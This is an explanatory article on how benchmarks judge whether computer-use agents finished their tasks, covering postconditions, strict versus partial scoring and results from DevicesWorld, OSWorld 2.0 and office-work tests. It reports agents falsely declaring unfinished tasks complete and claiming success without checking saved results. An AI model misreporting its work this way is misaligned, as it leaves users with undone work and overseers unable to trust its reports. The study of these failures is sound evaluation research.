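# Judging whether a computer-use agent finished its task: final-state checks and jointly required results

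## Tasks, states and success conditions

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its interface. It receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes, and some agents also run commands or code. Users give these agents tasks on phones, desktops and websites. To compare agents, researchers need to know whether each task was completed. Executable benchmarks test this by running the agent on working applications in an emulated phone, a virtual machine or a self-hosted website. When the agent stops, a program checks what the applications now contain. The agent passes if the contents are right, normally regardless of which clicks produced them.

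Suppose an office worker asks an agent to "move Thursday's supplier call to Monday at 10:00, correct the date in the project spreadsheet, and email the supplier the new time." The request involves a calendar, a spreadsheet and a mail program. A program that checks the agent's work needs a known starting state and an exact statement of what each application should contain at the end, whereas a colleague glancing at the screen might call the task finished as soon as the event appears on Monday.

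### The parts of an executable test

An executable test consists of an instruction, a set-up of the initial state, a run, a check of the final state and a clean-up. The instruction is the request in everyday language. The set-up puts the applications into a known state before the agent sees them. For the supplier call, it would enter the call on Thursday, write Thursday's date into one cell of the spreadsheet, store the supplier's address, and set the clock to a fixed date so that "Monday" refers to one particular day. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 116 tasks on an emulated phone, resets the device to the same minute of 15 October 2023 before every task. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, opens files and windows in advance so that the agent starts in the middle of somebody's work.

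A task's set-up can be faulty because it omits information the agent needs or because it already completes the task. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) screen candidate tasks for both faults in *DevicesWorld*, a benchmark of 6,140 tasks that span phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home. AndroidWorld fills its tasks with random names, numbers and dates, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that no automatic procedure confirms beforehand that every combination is feasible.

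The agent repeatedly looks at the screen and acts until it declares itself finished or reaches its step limit. The limit was 15 steps in the original OSWorld experiments and is 50 in DevicesWorld; in AndroidWorld it is typically twice the number of steps a person needed. Benchmarks differ in how they score runs that reach the limit. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes a harness that checks the applications whether the agent stopped or ran out of steps. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a conversation that reaches the limit scores zero, according to *SpeechGym* (2026). An agent that finished all the work but kept acting until it reached the limit would therefore pass under OpenComputer's rule and fail under τ²-bench's.

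The check comes next, sometimes after minor tidying by the test software. OpenComputer's harness, for example, tries a final save in applications where saving matters, so an edit the agent left unsaved may still count. Finally, the clean-up removes whatever the run left behind. Otherwise, a Monday event created by one agent could still be in the calendar when the next agent started, and the second agent would get credit for it.

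### State, postconditions and the verdict

The environment state is everything the applications, files and devices in the test hold at a given moment, whether or not it shows on the screen. For a test with *n* devices, Li and colleagues write it as a list of *n* device states and distinguish it from the observation, which is the part the agent sees. In the supplier errand, the two are easy to confuse because a calendar open at next week shows the new Monday event but hides the Thursday one, which may still be there. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one run. The final state is the environment state when the agent stops or runs out of steps.

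A postcondition is a statement about the final state that must be true for the task to count as done. The supplier errand has five:

1. The calendar holds exactly one supplier call on Monday, and it starts at 10:00.
2. The calendar holds no supplier call at the old time on Thursday.
3. In the saved spreadsheet file, the cell for the date of the call contains Monday's date.
4. The sent mail includes a message to the supplier's address that gives Monday at 10:00 as the new time.
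5. Nothing else has changed.

The calendar needs two conditions because an agent can copy an event instead of moving it. AndroidWorld uses a function called event_exists to check whether an agent has created a calendar event. The function suits that task, but a similar check for the supplier call would accept a calendar with the call on both days. The fifth condition is awkward to write as code because ordinary use of a computer changes irrelevant logs, timestamps and lists of recent files. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty by building six small applications whose whole state fits in a few text files. They give a reward of 1 only when the complete state equals a target state. They object to checks that look only for the requested change, because an agent can pass them while also doing something harmful.

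The program that reads the final state and tests the postconditions by fixed rules is the verifier. Its verdict can be written as a function:

*y* = V(*s*, *m*), where *y* is 0 or 1.

Here *s* is the final state and *m* is any text answer the agent returns. Under strict success, *y* is 1 only if every required postcondition holds. For the supplier errand, *m* plays no part, so the agent gets no credit for saying that the call has moved. If the task is to find out when the user last bought shampoo, nothing in the shop's records has to change, and the verdict depends on *m*. Some tasks require both a correct final state and a correct answer. *τ-bench* (2024), the forerunner of τ²-bench, gives its agents database tools instead of a screen and multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain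 all the information the customer needed, so the product is 1 only if both conditions hold.

The function omits the trajectory by design. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which adopts the final-state part of τ-bench's scoring, argues that many different trajectories may be correct as long as they lead to the target state. It also acknowledges that the verdict therefore ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Some benchmarks do include the trajectory. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on working copies of common kinds of website, defines its reward over the whole sequence of actions and states, although many of its checks examine what a database or page contains at the end.

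### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have long judged a process by what is true afterwards. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) built on work by Robert Floyd and proposed stating a program's purpose as assertions about the values of its variables after it has run. His notation P{Q}R means that if P holds before program Q starts, R holds when Q completes. P is the precondition, and R is what programmers now call the postcondition. Hoare's worked example is a program that divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. Its postcondition is that the quotient times *y*, plus the remainder, equals *x*, and that the remainder is smaller than *y*. This doesn't specify the number of subtractions, and a quite different division program could satisfy it.

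In an executable test, the set-up establishes P, the agent's run takes the place of Q, and the verifier tests R. Hoare wanted a proof covering every run that starts from P, but a verifier examines only one run and establishes nothing about the next. Hoare's notation also doesn't require the program to end, so a program stuck in an endless loop satisfies any postcondition. Agents avoid this problem because the step allowance ensures that every run reaches some final state.

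The practice of writing a goal as several facts joined by "and" comes from automated planning. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a planner for a robot that pushed boxes between locations. The program represented the world as a set of logical formulas, and each action had a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Pushing a box from *m* to *n* deletes the facts that the robot and the box are at *m*, and adds the facts that they are at *n*. The task "Get Boxes B and C to Location a" becomes AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and". If box B is at a but box C is not, only the first half of the formula is true, so the goal is not met.

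Moving the supplier call has the same form as pushing a box, because one fact (the call is on Thursday) must be removed and another (the call is on Monday) must be added. The fifth postcondition has to be explicit because a planner's goal formula constrains only the facts it includes. A plan that delivered both boxes but left a third blocking the doorway would satisfy a goal that covers only the two deliveries.

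### Success at the level of a step

Research on agents also reports "success" for single steps, where the word can mean different things. In the weakest sense, a step succeeds if the action runs without error. In Li and colleagues' setup, the environment returns a result or an error signal after each action. Typical errors are a reference to a button that does not exist or a command with faulty syntax. Clicking the wrong button raises no error, so the absence of an error shows only that the software accepted the input.

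Another measure is agreement with a human demonstration. A person performs the task once, and the researchers store each screen with the action taken there. A model later predicts the action for each stored screen, without any application running. *GoClick* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a step scores 1 if all the parameters of the predicted action match the recorded ones and 0 otherwise, and the step success rate is the average. The definition of a match varies considerably. *GoClick* requires the right type of action and a click inside the recorded element. A scoring script described in *Bel* (2026) accepts any point within 14% of the screen from the recorded one and does not check the type of action, so a model that declares the task finished and gives a point near the recorded click gets credit for the click.

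Success can also be partial, scored as the share of a task's conditions that hold. One AndroidWorld task has the agent write a note and then send its contents by text message. The code averages the results of the two checks, so a saved note with no message scores 0.5.

Local action success means that one action or one part of the task worked as intended, whatever happened to the rest. In the supplier errand, typing the correct date into the correct cell is a local success, and so is the whole calendar change, but neither is enough to make *y* equal to 1. Matching a demonstration is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the agent did what someone else once did on that screen. An agent can also make local errors and still complete the task. For example, it can open the wrong menu, get an error message, back out and still leave all five postconditions true.

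### From matching demonstrations to checking results

In 2023 the large datasets for training and testing these agents still relied on demonstrations. *Mind2Web* (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 websites and counted a task as successful only if the model matched the recorded element and operation at every step. On the easiest test set, the model with the best step rate matched 52.0% of steps and completed 5.2% of tasks. A smaller version matched 50.3% of steps and completed 7.1% of tasks, though the difference is only about five tasks out of 252. Before each step, the test supplied the correct history regardless of the model's earlier predictions, so the task figure does not show how often the model could finish a task on its own. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), which uses the dataset, describes the figure as completion under annotated steps, not a live browser run.

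Matching also rejects correct work. Mind2Web's pages were stored copies, so an action that no annotator had recorded failed at once, even if it would have reached the goal by another route. In *Android in the Wild*, a dataset of 715,142 recorded phone episodes, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) had people judge a sample of an agent's runs. This found more successes than full agreement with the demonstrations had shown. For instance, pressing the phone's back button instead of the application's counted as a mismatch. Rawles, Li and colleagues treated full agreement as a lower bound on true success and defended the method as cheap and reproducible.

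Checking results was already possible in small artificial settings, such as the toy web pages of MiniWoB++ and the simulated shop of WebShop. Zhou and colleagues extended this to realistic websites in 2023, calling it functional correctness. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) kept Mind2Web's step measures and added trials on live sites. OSWorld and AndroidWorld then brought execution-based checks to desktops and phones in 2024. Xie and colleagues argued that demonstration matching assumes a single solution and penalises other solutions. Rawles and colleagues added that real applications do not always respond the same way twice, and that agents can correct their own mistakes.

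Running an agent live is now a standard way to test it. *EgoUseBench* (2026) defines its success rate as the share of valid runs whose final website state satisfies the goal condition. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% success on AndroidWorld, where the best agent completed 30.6% of tasks in 2024. Tests that compare an agent's actions with recorded demonstrations are now used mainly alongside live tests, as in *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), or where accounts and changing content make live runs hard to repeat. *ElderBench* (2026) uses demonstrations because live runs are hard to repeat, and it merges several recorded routes through each task into one graph. An agent passes if its actions reach the graph's end point and it declares the task finished. The agent therefore doesn't have to follow a single correct path, but it still fails if it takes a valid route that none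 of the annotators took.

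## Why successful steps can leave a task unfinished

The supplier errand takes a few dozen clicks and keystrokes in three applications. An agent can get almost all of them right and still leave one of the five postconditions false. The simplest failure is to omit a result, as when the agent moves the call and corrects the spreadsheet but never writes the email, so the supplier still expects to talk on Thursday.

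A correct result can also end up in the wrong place. If the project folder holds an old copy of the spreadsheet, the agent may type Monday's date into that copy and save it. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which tests how agents cope with their own mistakes, describes an agent that ran a command to record the computer's resource use but saved the file in the user's home directory instead of the required location. In another case, an agent working on a presentation skipped naming the file, so the requested file never existed.

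Sometimes the result is in the right place but has the wrong value. The calendar may show the call at 10:00 p.m. on Monday, or the spreadsheet may contain the date of the following Monday. Other times the agent enters the right value but never saves it, so the screen shows Monday's date in the cell while the file on disk still contains Thursday's. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which tested agents on 440 tasks, found that agents working through the screen often followed a plausible sequence of menus and dialogs, then declared success without checking the exported file or the saved state.

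Finally, a later step can undo an earlier one. Suppose the agent adds the Monday event, then searches the calendar for "supplier call" to remove the old one and deletes everything it finds. The deletion satisfies the second postcondition, that there is no call on Thursday, but violates the first, that there is one call on Monday.

### When reaching one goal destroys another

A more careful agent would have deleted only the Thursday event. In some tasks, however, an agent that completes one part and then the other will undo the first part, whichever order it chooses. The standard example in automated planning has three blocks, A, B and C. A and B are on the table, and C is on A. The planner may move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, or ON(A, B) ∧ ON(B, C) in the notation used for the box-pushing robot.

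Suppose the planner first tries to get A onto B. It moves C off A and onto the table, then places A on B. It must then take A off again before it can move B onto C, so achieving the second half of the goal undoes the first. If the planner instead starts with the second half, it can put B straight onto C, but A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the planner must take B off C to reach it.

Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman. His 1973 thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, presents HACKER, a program that solved problems with a library of procedures and improved with practice. The solution, described in Cardiff University's teaching notes *BLOCKS WORLD*, is to interleave the two parts. The planner starts on A by moving C to the table, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B. The first move achieves neither half of the goal, so a planner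 that judged each move by the goals it immediately achieved would have no basis for choosing it.

In the version that fails, each half of the goal was true at some point, but never both at the same time. A log of completed subgoals would show two successes. A check of the final state returns 0 because B is on C but A is on the table. A planner could repair the damage here by rechecking both facts before stopping and putting A back on B. Likewise, the agent that deleted both calendar events could recheck Monday and re-enter the call.

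### Step accuracy and finished tasks

Even without such conflicts, small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a task needs *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with independent probability *p*, and no mistake can be repaired. The probability of finishing is then *pⁿ*. With 95% accuracy per step, an agent would finish 36% of 20-step tasks. With 99% accuracy, it would finish 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

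Real errors are not independent, which makes the step rate harder to interpret. Mind2Web's tasks need 7.3 actions on average, so if errors were independent, its best model's step rate of 52.0% would predict less than 1% of tasks completed, well below the 5.2% measured. One likely reason is that tasks differ in length and difficulty, and the model completes mostly the easy ones. Ten wrong steps can also spoil one task or ten, depending on whether they fall in the same task or in different ones. This is how the smaller Mind2Web model could match fewer steps and still complete more tasks. These models date from 2023, but the arithmetic applies to any agent.

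In *AndroidLens*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured step accuracy and live success for the same agents. The phone tasks take a person about 26 steps on average. In the offline test, each agent predicted the next action for stored screens, once with an instruction for that step and once with only the user's overall request. In the live test, the agents attempted 110 tasks on real phones, with up to 50 steps per task, and the language model GPT-4o judged from the screenshots whether they had reached a series of milestones.

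| Agent | Step score, told each step (of 100) | Step score, given only the request (of 100) | Live tasks finished (of 110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 81.3 | 51.2 | 6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.2 | 54.2 | 11 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 75.0 | 50.0 | 14 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 71.3 | 43.3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 69.7 | 45.6 | 8 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-7B | 61.4 | 45.7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.7 | 31.9 | 0 |
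| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 47.3 | 32.9 | 7 |

The agent that was best at carrying out single instructions finished 6 tasks, and the worst finished 7. Across the eight agents, the rank correlation between the single-instruction score and the number of finished tasks is only about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For the score based on the request alone, which also depends on working out what remains to be done, the correlation is about 0.6. Both figures are rough because there are only eight agents and few finished tasks. Cao and colleagues credit Mobile-Agent-E's lead in finished tasks to its separate modules for memory, planning and reflection. The live figures may also be slightly too high, because GPT-4o moves on once an agent has reached a milestone, so a result that the agent later undid could still count.

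Step accuracy can also understate how well an agent does live, where it can recover from mistakes. In a small example from *BacktrackAgent* (2025), the agent clicked in the recorded place on seven of ten steps and matched every recorded step in only one of three tasks, yet it achieved the goal in all three. *UItron* (2025) found that the same model consistently completed more tasks live than offline, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it live. Success doesn't depend only on recovery, however. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed the largest share of tasks, about 64%, but had the lowest score for recovering after a mistake.

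*OpenCUA* (2025) provides the best evidence in favour of step accuracy. It found a strong correlation between offline step success and live task success when agents had only 15 steps. That limit leaves agents little room to recover from mistakes, and the offline test accepts several alternative actions at each step, which is fairer than requiring them to match a single demonstration. Developers can therefore use such a test to compare models on short tasks without running them live. But the relation is a curve fitted to live results, so developers cannot predict how many tasks an agent will finish from its step rate without those results.

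Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found that genuine failures came more often from poor planning and checking than from errors in carrying out an action, such as misplaced clicks.

### Results spread over several devices

Li and colleagues built DevicesWorld, published in July 2026, for requests whose results have to appear on several devices. A task can involve up to four devices. The phones run on AndroidWorld's software and the desktops on OSWorld's. The simulated smart home has 11 kinds of device, from lights to robot vacuum cleaners. The agent's regular observations do not include the home's state, so the agent must query it.

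In one typical task, an agent reads a verification code on one phone and a contact on another, then submits a form in a desktop browser. Harder tasks require a note on a phone, a structured file on a desktop and a scheduled operation in the smart home.

Li and colleagues tested five systems on a fixed selection of tasks. Four were language models that chose actions directly: GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus. At each step, these models received the current screens and a text history of the last ten steps. The fifth system, UFO³, used GPT-5.5 within a framework that divided the request into subtasks for individual devices.

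Strict success was 12.5% for UFO³, 12.0% each for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, 10.5% for Claude Opus and 9.5% for Qwen. These percentages are consistent with a selection of 200 tasks, which would put the best and worst systems only six tasks apart. None of the five systems completed any task that combined a phone, a desktop and the smart home.

About 28.7% of the failed runs met at least one scored condition. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that many agents make useful progress but fail to complete the whole task. The other 71% or so met none, so most failures were not near misses. Some of those runs may still have made progress, since a step such as finding the right time in a calendar changes no file or setting and may earn no credit. If a task has only one scored condition, partial progress earns no credit.

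Of the failed runs, 41.7% ran out of steps or time. In 44.6% of these, the agent never obtained the information it needed. For example, it might switch repeatedly between calendar views without opening the event that contained the time. In 34.9%, the agent had the information, or had at least reached the output stage, but couldn't complete the operation on the target device, for example because it got stuck in a dialog for creating a file. In the remaining 20.5%, the agent received an explicit error message and couldn't find a way around the problem, often repeating nearly the same action.

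A failure in one part of a task can block work in another. In one calendar-conflict task, an agent read the policy and the spreadsheet on the desktop but couldn't get the correct time from the phone, so it never started updating the file. More steps would not necessarily have helped. Qwen averaged the most steps per task (33.5) and had the lowest success rate.

### Declaring an unfinished task complete

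The other 58.3% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete. The share ranged from 38.1% of Qwen's failures to 75.0% of GPT-5.5's. Only 28.7% of all failed runs met any scored condition, so the agent had met none in at least half of the runs it falsely declared complete.

Li and colleagues sort the false declarations into five types, according to the earliest major error that led to the failure. The most common type, at 45.1%, is a wrong final output or device state. The file, record or scheduled operation exists, but its contents are wrong, as when a spreadsheet lacks a column or a schedule lacks a setting. Agents often confirmed that a file existed or that a command had run without checking the file's contents.

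Unmet conditions on several devices account for another 25.7%. The agent worked on every device involved, but required conditions on at least two of them were still false when it stopped. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents checking only their most recent work, or treating "finished" signals from separate devices as proof that the whole task was done. A run that writes wrong values on two devices seems to fit both this type and the most common one.

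The remaining 29.2% is divided among three types:

- **A required part is missing.** The agent completes the main spreadsheet, say, and never sends the text message. This was most common in UFO³, at 20.4% of its false declarations. Dividing the request into subtasks did not prevent it, because the planner could fail to create a subtask for a required result.
- **The result is on the wrong device or in the wrong location.** An agent may write a note on the phone it has just read from, when the user wanted the note on the other phone. Claude Opus had the highest share, at 11.0%.
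- **The agent never confirms that the result was saved or sent.** It clicks the button and stops, and the verifier finds no file or message. GPT-5.5 had the highest share, at 19.7%.

Li and colleagues attribute the unconfirmed results to confusion between an action issued, an interface that looks right and a result that exists. In the supplier errand, the agent issues an action when it clicks "Send", and the interface looks right when the message window closes. The result exists only when the message is in the sent mail. A mail program without a connection could close the window and leave the message in the outbox. The verifier's fourth postcondition concerns only the sent mail, so neither the click nor the closed window affects the verdict.

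Many of these failures begin as ordinary errors on one device, such as a button the agent can't locate or a badly formatted file. Li and colleagues say this is true even of the tasks that no system completed. Some repeated timeouts on the phones may come from the test software. DevicesWorld therefore does not show that coordination between devices causes all of the failures. To isolate the effect of coordination, researchers would have to give the same agents the same subtasks one device at a time, and the published results include no such comparison.

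The comparison of architectures is not controlled either, because UFO³ and GPT-5.5 use the same underlying model but differ in their prompts, how they record history and how they issue actions. Compared with GPT-5.5, a smaller share of UFO³'s failures involved unmet conditions on several devices, and larger shares involved omitted parts and wrong locations. These differences in how the two systems failed are not evidence that a planner makes an agent better at checking its work.

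### Near-perfect scores in browser office work

Agents do far better when the work involves only a few office files. In December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, which tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted through clicks and keystrokes. A fixed program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%.

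That figure is an average with partial credit, not the share of tasks the agents fully completed. An agent that got one item in fifty wrong on every task would also score 98%, but its strict success would be zero. Here, two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for all the points Claude Opus lost and more than 90% of those GPT-6 Astra lost. Claude Opus scored 100% on the other 50 tasks, so its strict success would be about 96% even if it never fully completed either of those two.

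The leading agents had little trouble operating the software. Claude Opus, GPT-6.1 Terra and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis examined seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of their lost points. An agent that misreads a number can type it into the correct cell and save the file properly, but the result will still be wrong. Retrying often doesn't help. For four models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

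The agents seldom noticed their failures. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. This percentage is not comparable with DevicesWorld's 58.3%, which is a share of all failed runs, including those that ran out of steps. But both results show that an agent's own report of success is weak evidence, even when the agent is very capable.

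### Task length and the number of places

On a similar scale, DevicesWorld's average partial scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.26, while the best office agents scored 0.98. Most office tasks allowed 120 turns, or 170 if the agent had to deliver a second file, compared with 50 steps in DevicesWorld, so they allowed at least as much work. The best agents can therefore complete long sequences of screen operations when the results belong in one or two files. This fits the view that results spread over several devices are harder to complete.

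It does not establish that view, because the tests differ in too many other ways. The office agents are newer models. Their tasks came with the input files and a short brief, whereas a DevicesWorld agent may have to search several devices for what it needs. The tests also use different scoring items and tools. For example, an office agent could combine several browser actions in one turn.

Results within a single benchmark hold more of these factors constant. *WindowsWorld* (2026) sets professional tasks across Windows applications. The best agent tested, which used Gemini-3-flash, scored 50.32% on intermediate checks but only 20.44% on the final state. That agent's final-state score was 35.90% on the simplest level of tasks and 16.67% on a level that required conditional reasoning across applications. The harder tasks differ in both length and complexity, so this comparison can't separate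 their effects.

Length alone can cause an agent to fail a task. *OS-Marathon* (2026) gives agents very long, repetitive tasks on one virtual machine. GPT-5.4 completed 11.53% of them, no other agent reached 3%, and people completed 82.62%. The agent has to repeat the same work accurately many times and then carry out closing actions that the request only implies, and the task fails if it gets either part wrong. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) cites figures that show the same pattern. Leading agents exceed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, but the best one fully completed only 20.6% of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, with a partial score of 54.8%.

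The number of sources an agent must consult also seems to matter. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* also requires spreadsheets, presentations and memos, but its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects, each several weeks long, with thousands of input files in total. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (June 2026) reports that the leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. The relevant facts are spread over chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports, so an agent can produce a well-made spreadsheet and still fail because it overlooked a message that changed one of the figures.

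## Combining several required results into one verdict

A verifier that has tested each postcondition holds a list of ones and zeros. Let *cᵢ* be 1 if condition *i* is true of the final state and 0 if it is false. For a task with *k* conditions, strict success is the product of these values, and the partial score is their mean:

strict success = *c₁* × *c₂* × … × *cₖ*

partial score = (*w₁c₁* + *w₂c₂* + … + *wₖcₖ*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₖ*)

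The weights *w* set how much each condition counts. With equal weights, the partial score is the share of conditions that hold, which is how *OpenComputer* calculates its reward. An agent that completes everything in the supplier errand except the email gets a partial score of 4/5, or 0.8. Its strict success is 0, because one failed condition makes the product zero.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of product to define when an agent has delivered every file a task requires. Each file contributes two factors, one for whether it exists and one for whether its contents are valid. An empty spreadsheet with the right name contributes 1 × 0, so the whole delivery fails.

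The partial score depends on how finely a test's author divides the request, but strict success doesn't. The errand's first postcondition requires the calendar to hold exactly one supplier call on Monday, starting at 10:00. An author could split it into three: there is a call on Monday, there is no second one, and the call starts at 10:00. The product stays the same because all three already had to hold. The partial score of the run without the email rises from 4/5 to 6/7, or about 0.86, although the agent has done nothing more.

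### Conditions that link two applications

Each of the errand's conditions applies to a single application. This works because the request specifies the time, so the calendar and the email must both give Monday at 10:00. If the user had instead asked the agent to "move the call to any free hour on Monday and email the supplier the new time," several times would be correct. The calendar check could accept an event in any free hour, and the email check could accept a message naming any free hour. An agent that entered the call at 11:00 but wrote "14:00" in the email would pass both checks, and the supplier would call three hours late.

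The test needs a further condition that reads both applications:

time in the email = time in the calendar

The same applies to values created during the run. If the agent books a meeting room on a website and has to email the supplier the booking number, the test's author can't write that number into the verifier beforehand, so the verifier has to read it from the website's records and then look for it in the sent mail.

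A linking condition, such as requiring two times to match, does not replace the separate conditions on each result. An agent that misreads the calendar may choose an occupied hour and use it in both places, so that the two times agree but are both wrong.

### What separate pass rates imply about joint success

Suppose a tester knows how often each condition holds over many runs and wants to know how often all of them hold together. The separate pass rates set limits on the answer without fixing it. Let *pᵢ* be the share of runs in which condition *i* holds, and *P* the share in which every condition holds. A run that satisfies everything also satisfies the hardest condition, so *P* cannot exceed the lowest pass rate. Every unfinished run fails at least one condition, so the number of unfinished runs cannot exceed the number of failures added up over all conditions. Hence:

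1 − [(1 − *p₁*) + … + (1 − *pₖ*)] ≤ *P* ≤ the lowest *pᵢ*

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is 0.

If three conditions each hold in 90 of 100 runs, between 70 and 90 runs meet all three. The number is 90 if the same ten runs fail every condition, and 70 if each condition fails in a different ten. If the failures are independent, the expected share is 0.9³, or 72.9%, which is close to the bottom of the range. The range widens as conditions are added. With ten conditions at 90% each, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 90%, and independence would give about 35%.

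In OpenComputer's results, failed checks fall in the same tasks far more often than they would if checks passed independently. Its 1,000 tasks have 6.9 checks on average, and GPT-5.4, the strongest of eight agents, had a mean partial score of 88.4%. If every check passed independently with that probability, a rough estimate is that GPT-5.4 would finish 0.884^6.9 of the tasks, or about 43%, but it finished 68.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a mean score of 76.6%, would finish about 16% under the same assumption, but it finished 64.4%.

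These predictions are only illustrative, because they use the average number of checks for every task. A mixture of short and long checklists would raise them, since tasks with few checks are easier to complete. But the mixture would have to be extreme to explain the gap. If half the tasks had 2 checks and the other half about 12, the prediction for GPT-5.4 would be 51%.

Failed conditions probably cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others, as errors in single steps do. A single mistake can also make several conditions false. For example, an agent that works out the wrong date for "Monday" will put that date in the calendar, the spreadsheet and the email.

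### How far the unfinished tasks got

The mean partial score and the strict success rate together show how much of the unfinished work was right. Let *S* be the mean partial score, *P* the share of finished tasks and *u* the mean score of the unfinished ones. Each finished task scores 1, so *S* = *P* + (1 − *P*)*u*. Rearranged, this gives:

*u* = (*S* − *P*) / (1 − *P*)

For GPT-5.4, *u* is (0.884 − 0.683) / (1 − 0.683), or about 0.63. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it is (0.766 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.34. The two agents finished similar shares of the tasks, but on the tasks they didn't finish, GPT-5.4 passed nearly two thirds of the checks on average and Claude passed about one third. A developer might look for missed details in GPT-5.4's failed runs and for early breakdowns in Claude's.

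A mean score can hide an even larger difference. *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings of people at work into written instructions for agents, also reports that GPT-5.5 without such instructions had a mean score of 74.5% on 286 tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 74.7% on 64 tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office errands. But it fully completed 71.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks and only 23.4% of the MyPCBench tasks. The tasks it didn't complete had a mean score of about 12% on OSWorld-Verified and 67% on MyPCBench.

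Judging by the figures, most OSWorld-Verified tasks appear to give full credit or none, while MyPCBench gives credit for many separate parts. One MyPCBench restaurant booking task had eight requirements. Runs that made the main reservation but left the fallback restaurants and saved favourites incomplete still scored 55 out of 100.

### Long workflows in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 desktop workflows in which an agent has to get many such details right. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Nearly two thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or services.

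In one task, the user asks for reimbursement for a conference and a talk. The agent must read the reimbursement policy to find the right account codes, collect receipts from a mailbox and compare them with charges at a bank. It must then copy the user's employee number from an earlier claim, prepare three supporting documents, fill in the expense form and submit it. The run that Yuan and colleagues describe took 493 steps.

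The verifier tests the final state against 27.25 checkpoints per task on average, and the agent may satisfy them in any order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that charts the results, describes the checkpoints as weighted. Fixed rules decide most checkpoints, and model judges decide the rest, which account for 11.53% of the total score. Strict success leaves out the benchmark's separate checks for harmful side effects.

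Claude Opus 4.8 was the best agent in June 2026, with the 20.6% strict success and 54.8% partial score given earlier. It therefore earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't finish. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints with an independent probability of 54.8%, it would have finished fewer than one task in ten million. Here too, the agent's correct results were concentrated in some tasks and its errors in others.

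Strict success fell as tasks grew longer. Yuan and colleagues grouped the tasks by the time two annotators thought a person would need:

| Time a person needs | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
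| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row come from only 17 tasks, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them about one time in six. The downward trend is more convincing because it appears in all four models, although they all attempted the same tasks.

Agents seem to fail long tasks partly because they get much of the work wrong, and not only because strict scoring fails them for small mistakes. Yuan and colleagues report that on 76.3% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, the mean partial score of five models was below 0.3. Two of the five were weak models that averaged about 22% on the whole benchmark, so the stronger ones may have done better. Still, this result fits poorly with their statement that partial scores stay high on the longest workflows, which would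 mean that agents do most of the work and miss a few details.

### Newer results

Agents have since overtaken the June scores, but the official leaderboard does not show it. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), a tracker run by a company that builds such agents, noted on 3 September that the official table had not changed since 25 June. Most newer figures come from the companies' own announcements. Steel, another tracker, collects them and labels them as strict or partial:

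| System | Partial score | Strict success | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
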